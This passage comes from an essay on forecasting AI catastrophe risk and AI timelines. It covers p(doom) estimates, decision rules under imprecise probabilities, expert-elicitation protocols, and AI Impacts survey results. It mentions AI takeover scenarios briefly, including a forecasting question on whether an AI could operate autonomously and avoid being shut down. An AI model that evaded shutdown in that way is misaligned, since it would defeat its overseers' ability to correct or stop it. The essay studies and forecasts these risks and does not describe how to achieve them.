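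A newer project uses part of the asteroid method. As Harford describes it, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook uses AI forecasters to estimate the chance of AI disasters of many sizes, from a thousand deaths to the deaths of a tenth of humanity. People can observe the smaller disasters, which might help them estimate the risk of larger ones. The forecasters put the chance of the largest kind below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. This extrapolation is less reliable than it is for asteroids, because the same physics governs small and large impacts, while an AI takeover might not resemble any smaller accident.

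Without past cases or a model, forecasters have to rely on their own judgment. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that every p(doom) measures someone's degree of belief, and that the theory of such probabilities requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent. Two people with consistent beliefs can therefore give very different probabilities. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor consider the best of its kind, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put the risk at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants' written reasons were mostly the same speculation anyone might offer.

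### Track records for rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record is little reason to trust an unexplained probability for a rare event. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates every rarer risk. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better under a logarithmic rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score.

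These figures are so high because the two forecasters answer different sets of questions, and luck in the questions outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, around 100,000 would be enough under either rule. If those questions all had true probabilities below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough, because roughly five of the events would happen when the second forecaster expected ten. So people can detect exaggerated small risks if they have enough comparable questions. But nobody can write 1,000 questions that resemble AI extinction, because it has no reference class.

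Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who think AI is powerful are more likely to study it and people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave aside most reasons the figures could be too low because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, or that it would increase the risk, as the essay also asserted. The reader agreed that policies should be helpful even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also be helpful if it is high.

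The essay's argument is narrower than its title might suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of clearly defined AI milestones because forecasters can build a track record on them. Their objection therefore applies much more to the risk example than to the date example.

In late 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organizations change. They summarize this position in four theses, none of which is a probability. They also plan to test AI regularly on long, open-ended research tasks to get early warning of its effects.

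### Ranges instead of single figures

People who find one number too precise can give a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests that an evaluator could put the chance of an AI model producing inaccurate information between 25% and 50%, instead of at 40%. Some people already do this informally. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has given a p(doom) of 10% to 25%.

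Imprecise probability theory formalizes such ranges. The forecaster holds a set of distributions, called a credal set, and treats none as the correct one. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) explains that each belief function corresponds to a credal set and a wider set means greater uncertainty.

In the risk example, the forecaster might feel able to commit only 10% to the dangerous world and 30% to the safer one, leaving 60% uncommitted. If all the uncommitted weight belonged to the safer world, the overall risk would be

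0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 2% = 8.8%.

If it all belonged to the dangerous world, the risk would be

0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 2% = 49.6%.

The forecaster would report a risk between 8.8% and 49.6%. Relative belief would convert the 10% and 30% back to the original split of 25 to 75, which gives a risk of 19%. The equal split would give 29%. A reader who saw only the 19% or only the 29% wouldn't know how much of it came from the conversion.

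Under this range of probabilities, the safeguard that costs $10 billion and prevents $100 billion of damage has an expected saving of between $8.8 billion and $49.6 billion. If it cost $5 billion, it would be worth buying at every probability in the range, and if it cost $60 billion, at none of them. At $10 billion, the range doesn't settle whether to buy it, because the answer depends on which probability the government uses.

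### Rules for choosing without a probability

To decide at that price, the government needs a further rule. It could judge each option by its worst expected result in the range. This rule favors buying the safeguard, because going without it could cost $49.6 billion on average. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a related method, the Choquet integral, for an idealized AI agent whose theories leave some probability unassigned. With a belief function, the method counts uncommitted weight toward the worst outcome it could belong to.

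The government could instead minimize its largest possible regret, meaning the extra cost of its choice compared with the better option. Buying could turn out to be $1.2 billion worse on average than not buying, while not buying could turn out to be $39.6 billion worse, so this rule also favors buying the safeguard.

Planners facing deep uncertainty often have many options and no agreed probabilities. In robust decision making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, analysts test each plan against many possible futures and look for plans that do acceptably well in most of them. They also identify the conditions under which a promising plan fails, so that planners can prepare for those conditions or change the plan.

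Considering different futures can reveal things that a good forecast leaves out. Harford retells the story of a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They hadn't considered whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, so even a perfect forecast of total demand wouldn't have been enough for them to decide what to build.

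*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends robust AI policies, meaning ones that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Early warning systems, whistleblower protections and requirements to report accidents would be useful whether AI becomes a superintelligence or develops more like earlier technologies. Policymakers can adopt these measures without agreeing on a p(doom).

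But the same Knight First Amendment Institute essay admits that some important policies aren't robust. Restricting access to powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate the market and make other risks worse. Encouraging open models could have the opposite effects. The essay recommends cautiously promoting competition and open models for now, while preparing to change course. Anyone who accepts that advice because of its likely results is making a probability judgment, even without numbers, by assuming that the danger from superintelligence is small enough or that there will be time to change course.

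If the government goes by average costs and refuses to pay $10 billion for the safeguard, it is acting as if the risk were below 10%. It doesn't need a precise figure, because any risk below 10% leads to the same decision, but it can't avoid acting as if the risk were either above or below that threshold. The mathematician Timothy Gowers is far too unsure about AI extinction to argue for any particular position on it. But in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he reasons that if mathematicians could cut the risk by 0.1%, the expected saving would be more than eight million lives. This calculation doesn't require knowing the overall risk, though it still needs an estimate of how much mathematicians would reduce it.

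A government can avoid implying any single probability by following the worst-case rule, but it will then sometimes turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose an event has a probability between 8.8% and 49.6%. One bet wins $70 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Another loses $60 if the event happens and wins $20 if it doesn't. Someone following the worst-case rule who was offered the bets one at a time, without knowing about the other, would refuse both, even though taking both guarantees a profit of $10. Anyone who bets using a single probability would accept at least one of them.

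The worst-case rule also becomes more extreme as ignorance grows. If the range ran from 0 to 100%, a government following the rule would pay up to $100 billion for the safeguard, as if the catastrophe were certain. Lohn expects something similar in practice and writes that high ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that motivate more aggressive policy. Narayanan and Kapoor start from much the same ignorance and conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development. They differ from Lohn on who should bear the burden of proof, and reporting the uncertainty more honestly can't settle that disagreement.

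## How to elicit distributions from experts

Few experts already have a whole distribution in mind, or one for each regime. They work it out when asked, and the result depends a good deal on the questions. For AI, much of the evidence on this comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

### Three answers from each researcher

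In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI research venues, and 2,778 of them took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most questions went to a random subset of respondents to keep the survey short. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the organizers paid people $50 and tested the questions on volunteers who said aloud what they thought each one meant. Respondents still had little time for any one distribution. The questionnaire for the previous round, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, allowed about 15 minutes for everything and asked for "current best guesses".

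AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers is still useful for its design, because it deliberately asked for the same beliefs in different ways, though its forecasts are now out of date. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that the combined forecast in 2023 gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. AI Impacts put similar questions to 1,580 researchers in the 2024 round (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*), and the median date for solving such a problem was then about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem.

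On questions about dates, every respondent gave three points on a cumulative distribution. Half, chosen at random, estimated how likely the milestone was within, say, 10, 20 and 40 years (the "fixed-years" version). The other half estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the "fixed-probabilities" version). Respondents with a settled distribution in mind would give points on the same curve in either version.

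### Twenty years or forty

They didn't. The table shows the median answers about two milestones: machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and machines that can do the same for every occupation.

| Median answer in 2023 | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
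| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

For tasks, the times were twice as long in the fixed-years version, with a 10% chance after 10 years instead of 5 and a 50% chance after 40 years instead of 20. Grace and colleagues found the same ratio after fitting curves to all the answers, with a 50% chance after 34 years in the fixed-years version and 17 in the other. Adamczewski shows that the effect was also large for a single job. In the fixed-years version, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to replace retail salespeople by 2043. In the other version, about 85% of respondents put their 50% date before 2043.

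Nobody knows which version of the question gets more accurate answers, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight. The well-known result of 2047 for all tasks, 24 years after the survey, therefore falls between two groups of answers that differ by a factor of two. Researchers can still use the survey to track changes over time, because the questions stay nearly the same. Even the version with the later forecasts gave 34 years in 2023, which was shorter than the 37 years from both versions combined in 2022.

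Respondents may take the numbers in the question as hints. Someone who has never thought about the date might assume that 10, 20 and 40 years cover the reasonable range and spread their probability accordingly. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a survey that used 1, 5 and 10 years instead, and asked when milestones would be "achieved and made public" rather than when they would be feasible.

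Event questions can be even more sensitive to format. In a 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute gave some people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them for the chance of human extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than when people answered in percentages. AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own survey, in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad from AI, because someone who believed 0.0001% and felt obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show which format elicits answers closer to what people believe.

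### Tasks and occupations

The gap between the two milestones is larger than the gap between the two versions. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, and the gap was also over 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. In the fixed-probabilities version, the median answers gave a 90% chance of automating all tasks within 50 years but only a 10% chance of automating all occupations within 40. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it.

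Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they point to two differences in the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so it covers only that scenario, while the question about occupations covers all scenarios. Respondents also answered the occupations question after estimating when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and after naming a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues add that some people may have taken "full automation" to mean that employers had adopted the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

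Expected disruption to science can't easily explain a gap of 69 years, since the disruption would have to be both very likely and very long. More probably, many respondents had no stable belief about either date and built one from whatever came to mind when they read the question. The survey also asked what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 for tasks and 93 for occupations.

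Readers seldom see both the date for tasks and the date for occupations. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and the other 13 gave neither.

### From three points to a curve

AI Impacts turned each person's three answers into a full curve by fitting a gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero, have one peak and tail off to the right. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, shape and scale, so it usually can't match all three points exactly. AI Impacts therefore used the curve with the smallest total squared error in the probabilities.

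In the case mentioned earlier, where a respondent's 90% chance became 99.98%, the odds changed by a factor of 777. Squared error hardly registers this, because it treats a move from 90% to nearly 100% as no worse than a move from 50% to 60%. Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead. If the respondent said p and the curve gives q, the loss is

−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)].

The log loss is smallest when the fitted probability q equals the respondent's probability p, and it grows without limit as q approaches a certainty that the respondent didn't express. By this measure, changing a respondent's 90% to 99.98% is more than 25 times as bad as changing 50% to 60%. Refitting with the log loss eliminated the extreme misses, which had affected more than 15% of respondents.

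It hardly changed the combined forecast, though, and neither did replacing the gamma distribution with other standard families or with flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. Most of the original fits had been acceptable, and averaging hid the effect of the poor ones, although Adamczewski admits not fully understanding why the effect was so small. For anyone who uses only the combined forecast, the wording of the question matters far more than the choice of curve.

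A fitted gamma curve always rises to 100%, so it can't represent someone who thinks the milestone might never arrive. The fixed-probabilities version couldn't record that belief well either, since it asked people to type a number of years. For all tasks, the median answer for the 90% date was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000 years. A few respondents must have typed enormous numbers, perhaps because they meant "never".

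### Two regimes in a single-peaked curve

The choice of curve matters much more for one person than for the average of thousands. Suppose the forecaster in the date example took the survey at the start of 2026. They would give 2028, 2032 and 2048 as their 10%, 50% and 90% points. The best-fitting gamma curve, judged by squared error, peaks in late 2028 and then declines steadily. It gives about 14%, 46% and 95% at the three dates, which is fairly close to the forecaster's answers. But it puts about 35% of the probability between the start of 2031 and the start of 2037, where the forecaster puts only 2%.

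A better-fitting curve wouldn't solve this. Any curve with one peak that passes exactly through the three points must put about 12% or more between the median and the start of 2037, because it has to spread 40% between the median and the 90% point without dipping and then rising again. The forecaster gives that period about 1%. The fixed-years version wouldn't help either. The forecaster would report 51% within 10 years, 80% within 20 and practically 100% within 40, and a reader couldn't tell from those answers that the forecaster gives the early 2030s almost no probability.

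Asking about closer dates would reveal the gap. If an expert gave a 49% chance by 2031 and a 51% chance by 2037, only 2% would fall between those dates. But the person writing the questions would have to suspect a gap and know roughly where to look.

### Intervals that are too narrow

In experiments, experts' 10% and 90% points are usually too close together, and no method of fitting a distribution to those points can correct this. Researchers test for it by asking many people for intervals around quantities with known answers and counting how often the answers fall outside them.

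In an early study, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students for intervals they were 98% sure contained the true values of quantities they could have looked up. The true value should have fallen outside about 20 of every 1,000 intervals, but in one set of 1,000 it fell outside 426. Other students got feedback on a first set of questions before trying a second, and this cut their misses by less than half.

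Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in 2004 that people's intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been, and that the question format made a big difference. People did worst when they gave a whole range at once, and better when they answered separate questions for the low and high values, probably because each question made them search for different reasons. They were also much less overconfident when choosing between two possible answers, so someone who handles event questions well may still give intervals that are too narrow.

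These were mostly general-knowledge questions, so the results might be weak evidence about experts forecasting in their own field. A few answers in the AI survey suggest that experts have the same problem. According to Adamczewski, more than a quarter of the researchers gave a probability of exactly 100% that machines would be able to replace retail salespeople by 2073, 50 years ahead. This leaves no room for a war, a ban on research or a mistake in their own reasoning.

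Todd has checked five formal forecasts of AI progress against what happened, and three outcomes fell inside the stated intervals. Two misses alone are weak evidence of poor calibration. If these were 80% intervals and the five errors were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two about a quarter of the time. But both misses were in the same direction. On one programming benchmark, Todd expected AI to score 23% by the end of 2026, and it reached 53% a year early. Todd had been unsure whether a recent speedup would last and often forecast a value halfway between the faster and slower trends. This resembles reporting 2037 in the date example. Intervals around such midpoints will tend to miss together, because one wrong assumption about the trend affects them all.

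### SHELF and the roulette method

Statisticians have developed slower procedures that try to prevent these mistakes. One of the most widely used is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, developed by Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley. A trained facilitator meets a small group of experts and takes them through these steps:

1. The facilitator circulates a summary of the evidence and a precise definition of the quantity, and the experts practise on a question with a known answer.
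2. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, then the median, then the quartiles. Starting with the extremes discourages them from settling on a favorite value and adjusting too little.
3. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows the group all the curves.
4. The experts explain why they differ.
5. The group agrees on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after reading the evidence and hearing the discussion.
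6. The facilitator reads back some consequences, such as the chance of a value above some high threshold, and the group corrects anything that looks wrong.

The imaginary observer in the fifth step lets experts contribute to a joint answer without giving up their own views. If two experts expect 2029 and two expect 2045, and neither pair can refute the other, an impartial observer should take both dates seriously. The group could then agree on a curve with two peaks, but only if the facilitator's software can draw one. Fitting a standard curve in the third step would repeat the survey's mistake.

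In the second step, experts can use the roulette method instead of naming quantiles. The facilitator draws a row of boxes, each covering a range of values, and the expert distributes a fixed number of chips among them. With 20 chips, each represents 5%. The forecaster in the date example would produce something like this:

| Years | Chips | Forecaster's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2028 | 5 | 25% |
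| 2029–2031 | 5 | 25% |
| 2032–2034 | 0 | 0.3% |
| 2035–2037 | 0 | 2% |
| 2038–2040 | 1 | 6% |
| 2041–2043 | 3 | 12% |
| 2044–2046 | 3 | 15% |
| 2047–2049 | 2 | 10% |
| 2050–2052 | 1 | 4% |

The two empty boxes make the gap obvious. But a chip can't represent less than 5%, so experts tend to give unlikely outcomes either no probability or too much. The choice of boxes may also suggest a range to them, just as the survey's fixed years do.

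Daniel Goldstein and David Rothschild tested a similar technique on members of the public in 2014. Participants watched a rapid series of numbers, whose distribution the researchers knew, and then described that distribution. Some built the whole distribution on a screen, and the averages and intervals a computer calculated from it were more accurate than those other participants gave when asked for them directly. The experiment shows that people can report a distribution they have just seen, but building one for something that has never happened is harder.

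### The IDEA protocol

SHELF workshops take hours and usually cover only a few quantities. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is quicker and works by email or online. Experts research the question alone and answer privately, then see everyone's answers without names. With a facilitator's help, they exchange evidence and clear up different readings of the question, but they don't try to agree. Each then gives a second private answer, and the organizers average the results.

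The discussion could be especially valuable for AI, where researchers seem not to realize how much they disagree. In the 2023 survey, the middle 70% of answers for when there would be a 50% chance of machines being able to do all tasks ranged from 7 to 50 years (Adamczewski). Yet only 10% of respondents thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when such machines would exist (Grace and colleagues). Discussion would also reveal which researchers took "full automation" to mean adoption.

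In the IDEA protocol, experts give four numbers for each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. They choose the range before putting a percentage on it, so they don't have to work out how wide an 80% interval should be. Analysts then rescale all the intervals to the same confidence level. If an expert gives a range of 2030 to 2040, with a best guess of 2034 and 60% confidence, the analyst multiplies the distance on each side of 2034 by 80/60 and gets an 80% interval from late 2028 to 2042.

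Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the four questions in 2010 in three studies, with 21, 24 and 34 experts. Two groups predicted rates of infectious disease and the third predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Their 80% intervals contained the truth 68% of the time, so the experts were still overconfident, but much less so than in most earlier research. Two of the studies also included the usual three questions with a preset confidence level. The four-question format did better, but with so few experts the size of the advantage is uncertain.

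Stretching an interval assumes that the probability declines smoothly beyond its ends. That assumption fails in the date example, where an interval ending in 2031 has almost no probability just after it and a second peak 14 years later.

### Questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's "classical model" tests whether a particular expert's intervals can be trusted, which neither of the previous procedures does. Along with the questions of interest, experts answer calibration questions from their own field, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each one, they give their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.

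These quantiles divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest range, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the highest. Nane and Cooke (2023), in *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores*, describe how the model measures departures from this pattern. If s₁ to s₄ are the shares that fell in each range, p₁ to p₄ are the expected shares, and there were n questions, the analyst calculates

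2n × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

and converts the result to the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. A high probability is a good score.

If an expert answers ten questions and five true values fall in each of the two middle ranges, the score is about 0.55. If three fall in each middle range and two in each outer one, four of the ten are outside the 90% intervals and the score is 0.10. If six are outside, three on each side, the score is 0.002. The score of 0.10 looks lenient, since a calibrated expert would have four or more of ten values outside the intervals only about 1.3% of the time. Nane and Cooke acknowledge that the approximation isn't very good for small sets of questions, and that the test can detect only large differences between experts.

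Cooke's approach has the longest record of the three. Nane and Cooke draw on 49 studies in which 526 experts made 6,761 forecasts of quantities from their own fields. Each expert answered at least 7 calibration questions, and most often 10. An analyst can use the experts' scores on these questions to weight their distributions when combining them.

AI progress is now fast enough that calibration questions about it can resolve within months. In spring 2026, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The median answer was 3.4 hours. If an expert's intervals turn out too narrow on ten questions like this, their intervals for 2040 are probably too narrow too. Doing well is weaker evidence, because an expert can extend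 a trend accurately by six months and still be wrong about whether it will last ten years.

### Asking about regimes

All these procedures ask for the whole distribution at once. An expert whose forecast depends on a slowdown or a technical breakthrough then has to combine the regimes mentally before answering. It is easier to ask for the parts and let a computer combine them:

1. Ask for the chance that the event never happens, or doesn't happen before some distant date.
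2. Ask which facts would change the forecast most, and turn the answers into two to four regimes that don't overlap and together cover every other possibility. Then ask for the probability of each.
3. Within each regime, ask for the lowest and highest plausible dates first, and then for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles.
4. Combine the answers, show the expert the resulting curve along with a few of its consequences, and let them change any of the earlier answers.

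In the first step, the forecaster in the date example would say that the capability is certain to arrive eventually. In the second, they would say that an early regime and a late one are equally likely. In the third, they would give late 2027, 2029 and early 2030 for the early regime, and late 2039, 2045 and early 2050 for the late one. These answers are enough to reconstruct the two-peaked curve, unlike the three numbers from the survey's method.

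If the forecaster gave a 10% chance to "never" in the first step and split the remaining 90% equally between the regimes, the median would move from early 2032 to early 2040. LEAP's two-part question about artificial general intelligence already separates the chance that it arrives from the date of arrival.

The last step guards against unintended gaps. A facilitator might point out that the forecaster has given only a 2% chance to arrival between the start of 2031 and the start of 2037. Some forecasters would stand by that, but others would say 10% sounds more reasonable, and might realize they had forgotten the possibility of a short slowdown that ends after a few years. They could then move eight percentage points from the two original regimes to a new one in the middle, which would bring the total for that period to about 10%.

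The same steps work for an event question. In the risk example, the expert would give the dangerous world a 25% probability, with a 70% risk in that world and 2% in the other. If they had earlier put the overall risk at 5%, the facilitator would show them that the parts imply 19% and ask which answer they want to change. They may be right to change the parts, since someone may have a better feel for the overall risk than for the risk in a world they have just invented.

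Researchers have tested some of these steps separately. The Soll and Klayman experiments support asking for the low and high dates one at a time. Tests of the four-question format support letting experts choose their own confidence level, which could replace the fixed quantiles in the third step. The graphical experiment gives some support for working from a picture. LEAP has used a separate question about arrival, but that doesn't show whether a separate question works better than the alternative.

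The most worrying evidence concerns the choice of regimes. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. When the researchers removed several major causes from the diagram, the share for "all other problems" should have risen from 8% to 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. Experts who receive a ready-made list of AI regimes will probably give too little weight to whatever the list leaves out, so there is good reason to have them name their own regimes before seeing anyone else's.

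Nobody appears to have tested the full sequence on AI dates. A survey could do so by giving a random half of the respondents the regime questions and the rest the usual three-point questions, as AI Impacts already does to test its two versions. If both halves also answered questions that resolve within a year, the organizers could check which method's intervals contained the true answer as often as their stated probabilities implied.

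## Whether beliefs about AI have two peaks, and what pooling does to them

Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence on two-peaked beliefs is indirect. It bears on both whether forecasters disagree with each other and whether individual forecasters have two-peaked beliefs. A group can split into an early camp and a late camp even though each member's forecast has one peak. Or all the members can have the same two-peaked forecast because each is torn between early and late dates, like the forecaster in the date example. The group's average curve can look the same in both cases.

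### Two clusters in the 2023 survey

The clearest sign of two camps comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers. Adamczewski used each respondent's fitted curve to find their probability of automation by a given year, then plotted those probabilities as a histogram. For the automation of all occupations by 2040 or 2060, most probabilities were close to 0% and a minority were higher. For 2080 and 2100, there was one big cluster near 0% and another near 100%. For 2500, most probabilities were close to 100%. The histograms for the automation of all tasks changed in a similar but milder way, and never had two strong clusters.

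A histogram like this can have two clusters even if people aren't split into two camps. Suppose people's median dates form a single peak around 2080, with a standard deviation of 30 years, and each person's own forecast has a standard deviation of only 10 years. Most people's medians are then far enough from 2080 that they are almost sure whether arrival will come by that year. If all the curves are normal, a third of the group gives arrival by 2080 less than a 10% chance, a third gives it more than 90%, and a third is in between. If each person's forecast also had a standard deviation of 30 years, the probabilities would be spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

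So the clusters may show only that people's estimates for occupations differed by more than each person's own uncertainty. For tasks, the differences between people were smaller relative to that uncertainty.

The survey's two question formats may also have contributed. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years were asked about no year after 2073, so their figures for 2080 and 2100 come from the fitted curve. Even for 2073, 85% of them gave full automation a probability of 60% or less. But among respondents who gave dates for fixed probabilities, about 15% put a 90% chance on full automation by 2058. The upper cluster for 2080 therefore probably comes largely from this second group.

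### Two camps by design

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 250-fold gap that Lohn tried to explain comes from this study. The institute recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts.

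The participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

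| Median chance of existential catastrophe | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even the concerned group's small shift had little to do with the sceptics. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release. The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also didn't expect events before 2030 to resolve much of their disagreement. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would conclude by then that an AI could operate autonomously and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap.

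The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the study can't show how common each view is. It does show that their disagreement persisted after long and careful discussion. It also suggests that the size of the gap depends on the question. When the institute asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

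Forecasters look less divided when they weren't selected for disagreeing. In the 2022 forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discussed, 29 AI experts estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. All but two of their estimates were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate was 100 billion times the lowest. The median estimate was 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters, a ratio of about eight, so the gap between the two groups was much smaller than the range within each.

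In a February 2026 survey, 59 people who attended a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The middle half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%. Answers from 20% to 29% were the most common, but a second cluster was above 50%, including nine people at 70% or more. The question's wording may explain some of these differences. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, another found disempowerment hard to define, and a third didn't count futures in which people deliberately hand power to a successor species that keeps many of their values.

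The same people were much less divided about dates. For the middle half, the year by which artificial general intelligence (AGI) had a 50% chance of arriving fell between 2031 and 2036, and nobody gave a year later than 2045. But they had chosen to work on the problem, and experts who think AGI is a century away seldom attend such summits.

### Peaks that depend on the scale

The ranges that a poll offers can also create apparent peaks. Suppose an online poll about AI catastrophe has four options: below 1%, 1% to 10%, 10% to 50%, and above 50%. They receive 34%, 19%, 17% and 31% of the answers. A distribution with a single broad peak can produce these results, even though they look like two camps with few people in the middle.

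The hump appears on the log-odds scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds in place of the probability. On this scale, moving from 1% to 0.1% is about as big a step as moving from 10% to 1%. The scale has no ends, because there is always a smaller probability. The two middle options therefore cover limited stretches of the scale, while the outer two extend without limit. In the made-up poll, people's log-odds follow a single bell curve centered at a probability of about 8%, with a standard deviation of 5, which is large enough to put most people outside the two middle ranges. One reader used this curve to explain the results of a real poll that others had read as bimodal.

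A bell curve of log-odds centered on even odds has two peaks on the ordinary probability scale whenever its standard deviation is more than about 1.4. Both descriptions of the group are accurate, so a single peak in log-odds doesn't make the two camps an illusion. The log-odds scale suits questions about how much evidence it would take to change people's minds, and ordinary probabilities suit questions about what they would pay for a safeguard. Anyone who reports two peaks has to say which scale they used.

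### Individual forecasters

Most published forecasts by individuals have one peak and a long right tail. Toby Ord divided Daniel Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast by presidential term and found a chance of about 10% per year for the rest of the current term, 9% for the next and 3% for the one after that. If there is a second peak, it lies in the 24% of the probability that falls after those three terms. The three 2023 forecasts that Ord compared also had one peak and a long right tail.

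Even the argument that AI will arrive "this decade or bust" doesn't produce a second peak. In the earlier illustration of that argument, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year, if it hasn't already, drops from 10% to 3% after 2030. The overall probability of arrival is then 6.6% for 2030 and 1.8% for 2031, and it keeps falling. To get a second peak, the forecaster would need a reason for the annual chance to rise again, such as the end of a long treaty.

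Single-peaked curves are weak evidence about what people believe, because many of the methods used to make them can't produce any other shape. Some people who answered the health economist's survey on the steps to AI catastrophe said that their beliefs had two peaks and that the form couldn't record this. It asked for one probability per step, so someone torn between 5% and 95% would have had to answer somewhere in between. These comments show that some people have two-peaked beliefs, but not how common such beliefs are.

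A common story among people worried about AI is that humans either fail to align a very powerful AI and everyone dies, or succeed and the result is close to utopia. This gives a distribution with one peak near 0% of the future's possible value and another near 100%. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution*, an online essay, puts much more weight on outcomes between the two. Its author expects AI to improve gradually, so that weaker systems will have changed the world and made it more resilient before any AI could take over. The author also thinks that AI may be superhuman at mathematics and science without being superhuman at everything else, and that people may find it easier to trade with AIs than is often assumed. The author thinks alignment may be fairly easy too, but doubts that humanity would use it to pursue the most ambitious moral goals, so the future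 would be a compromise between many parties, much like the present.

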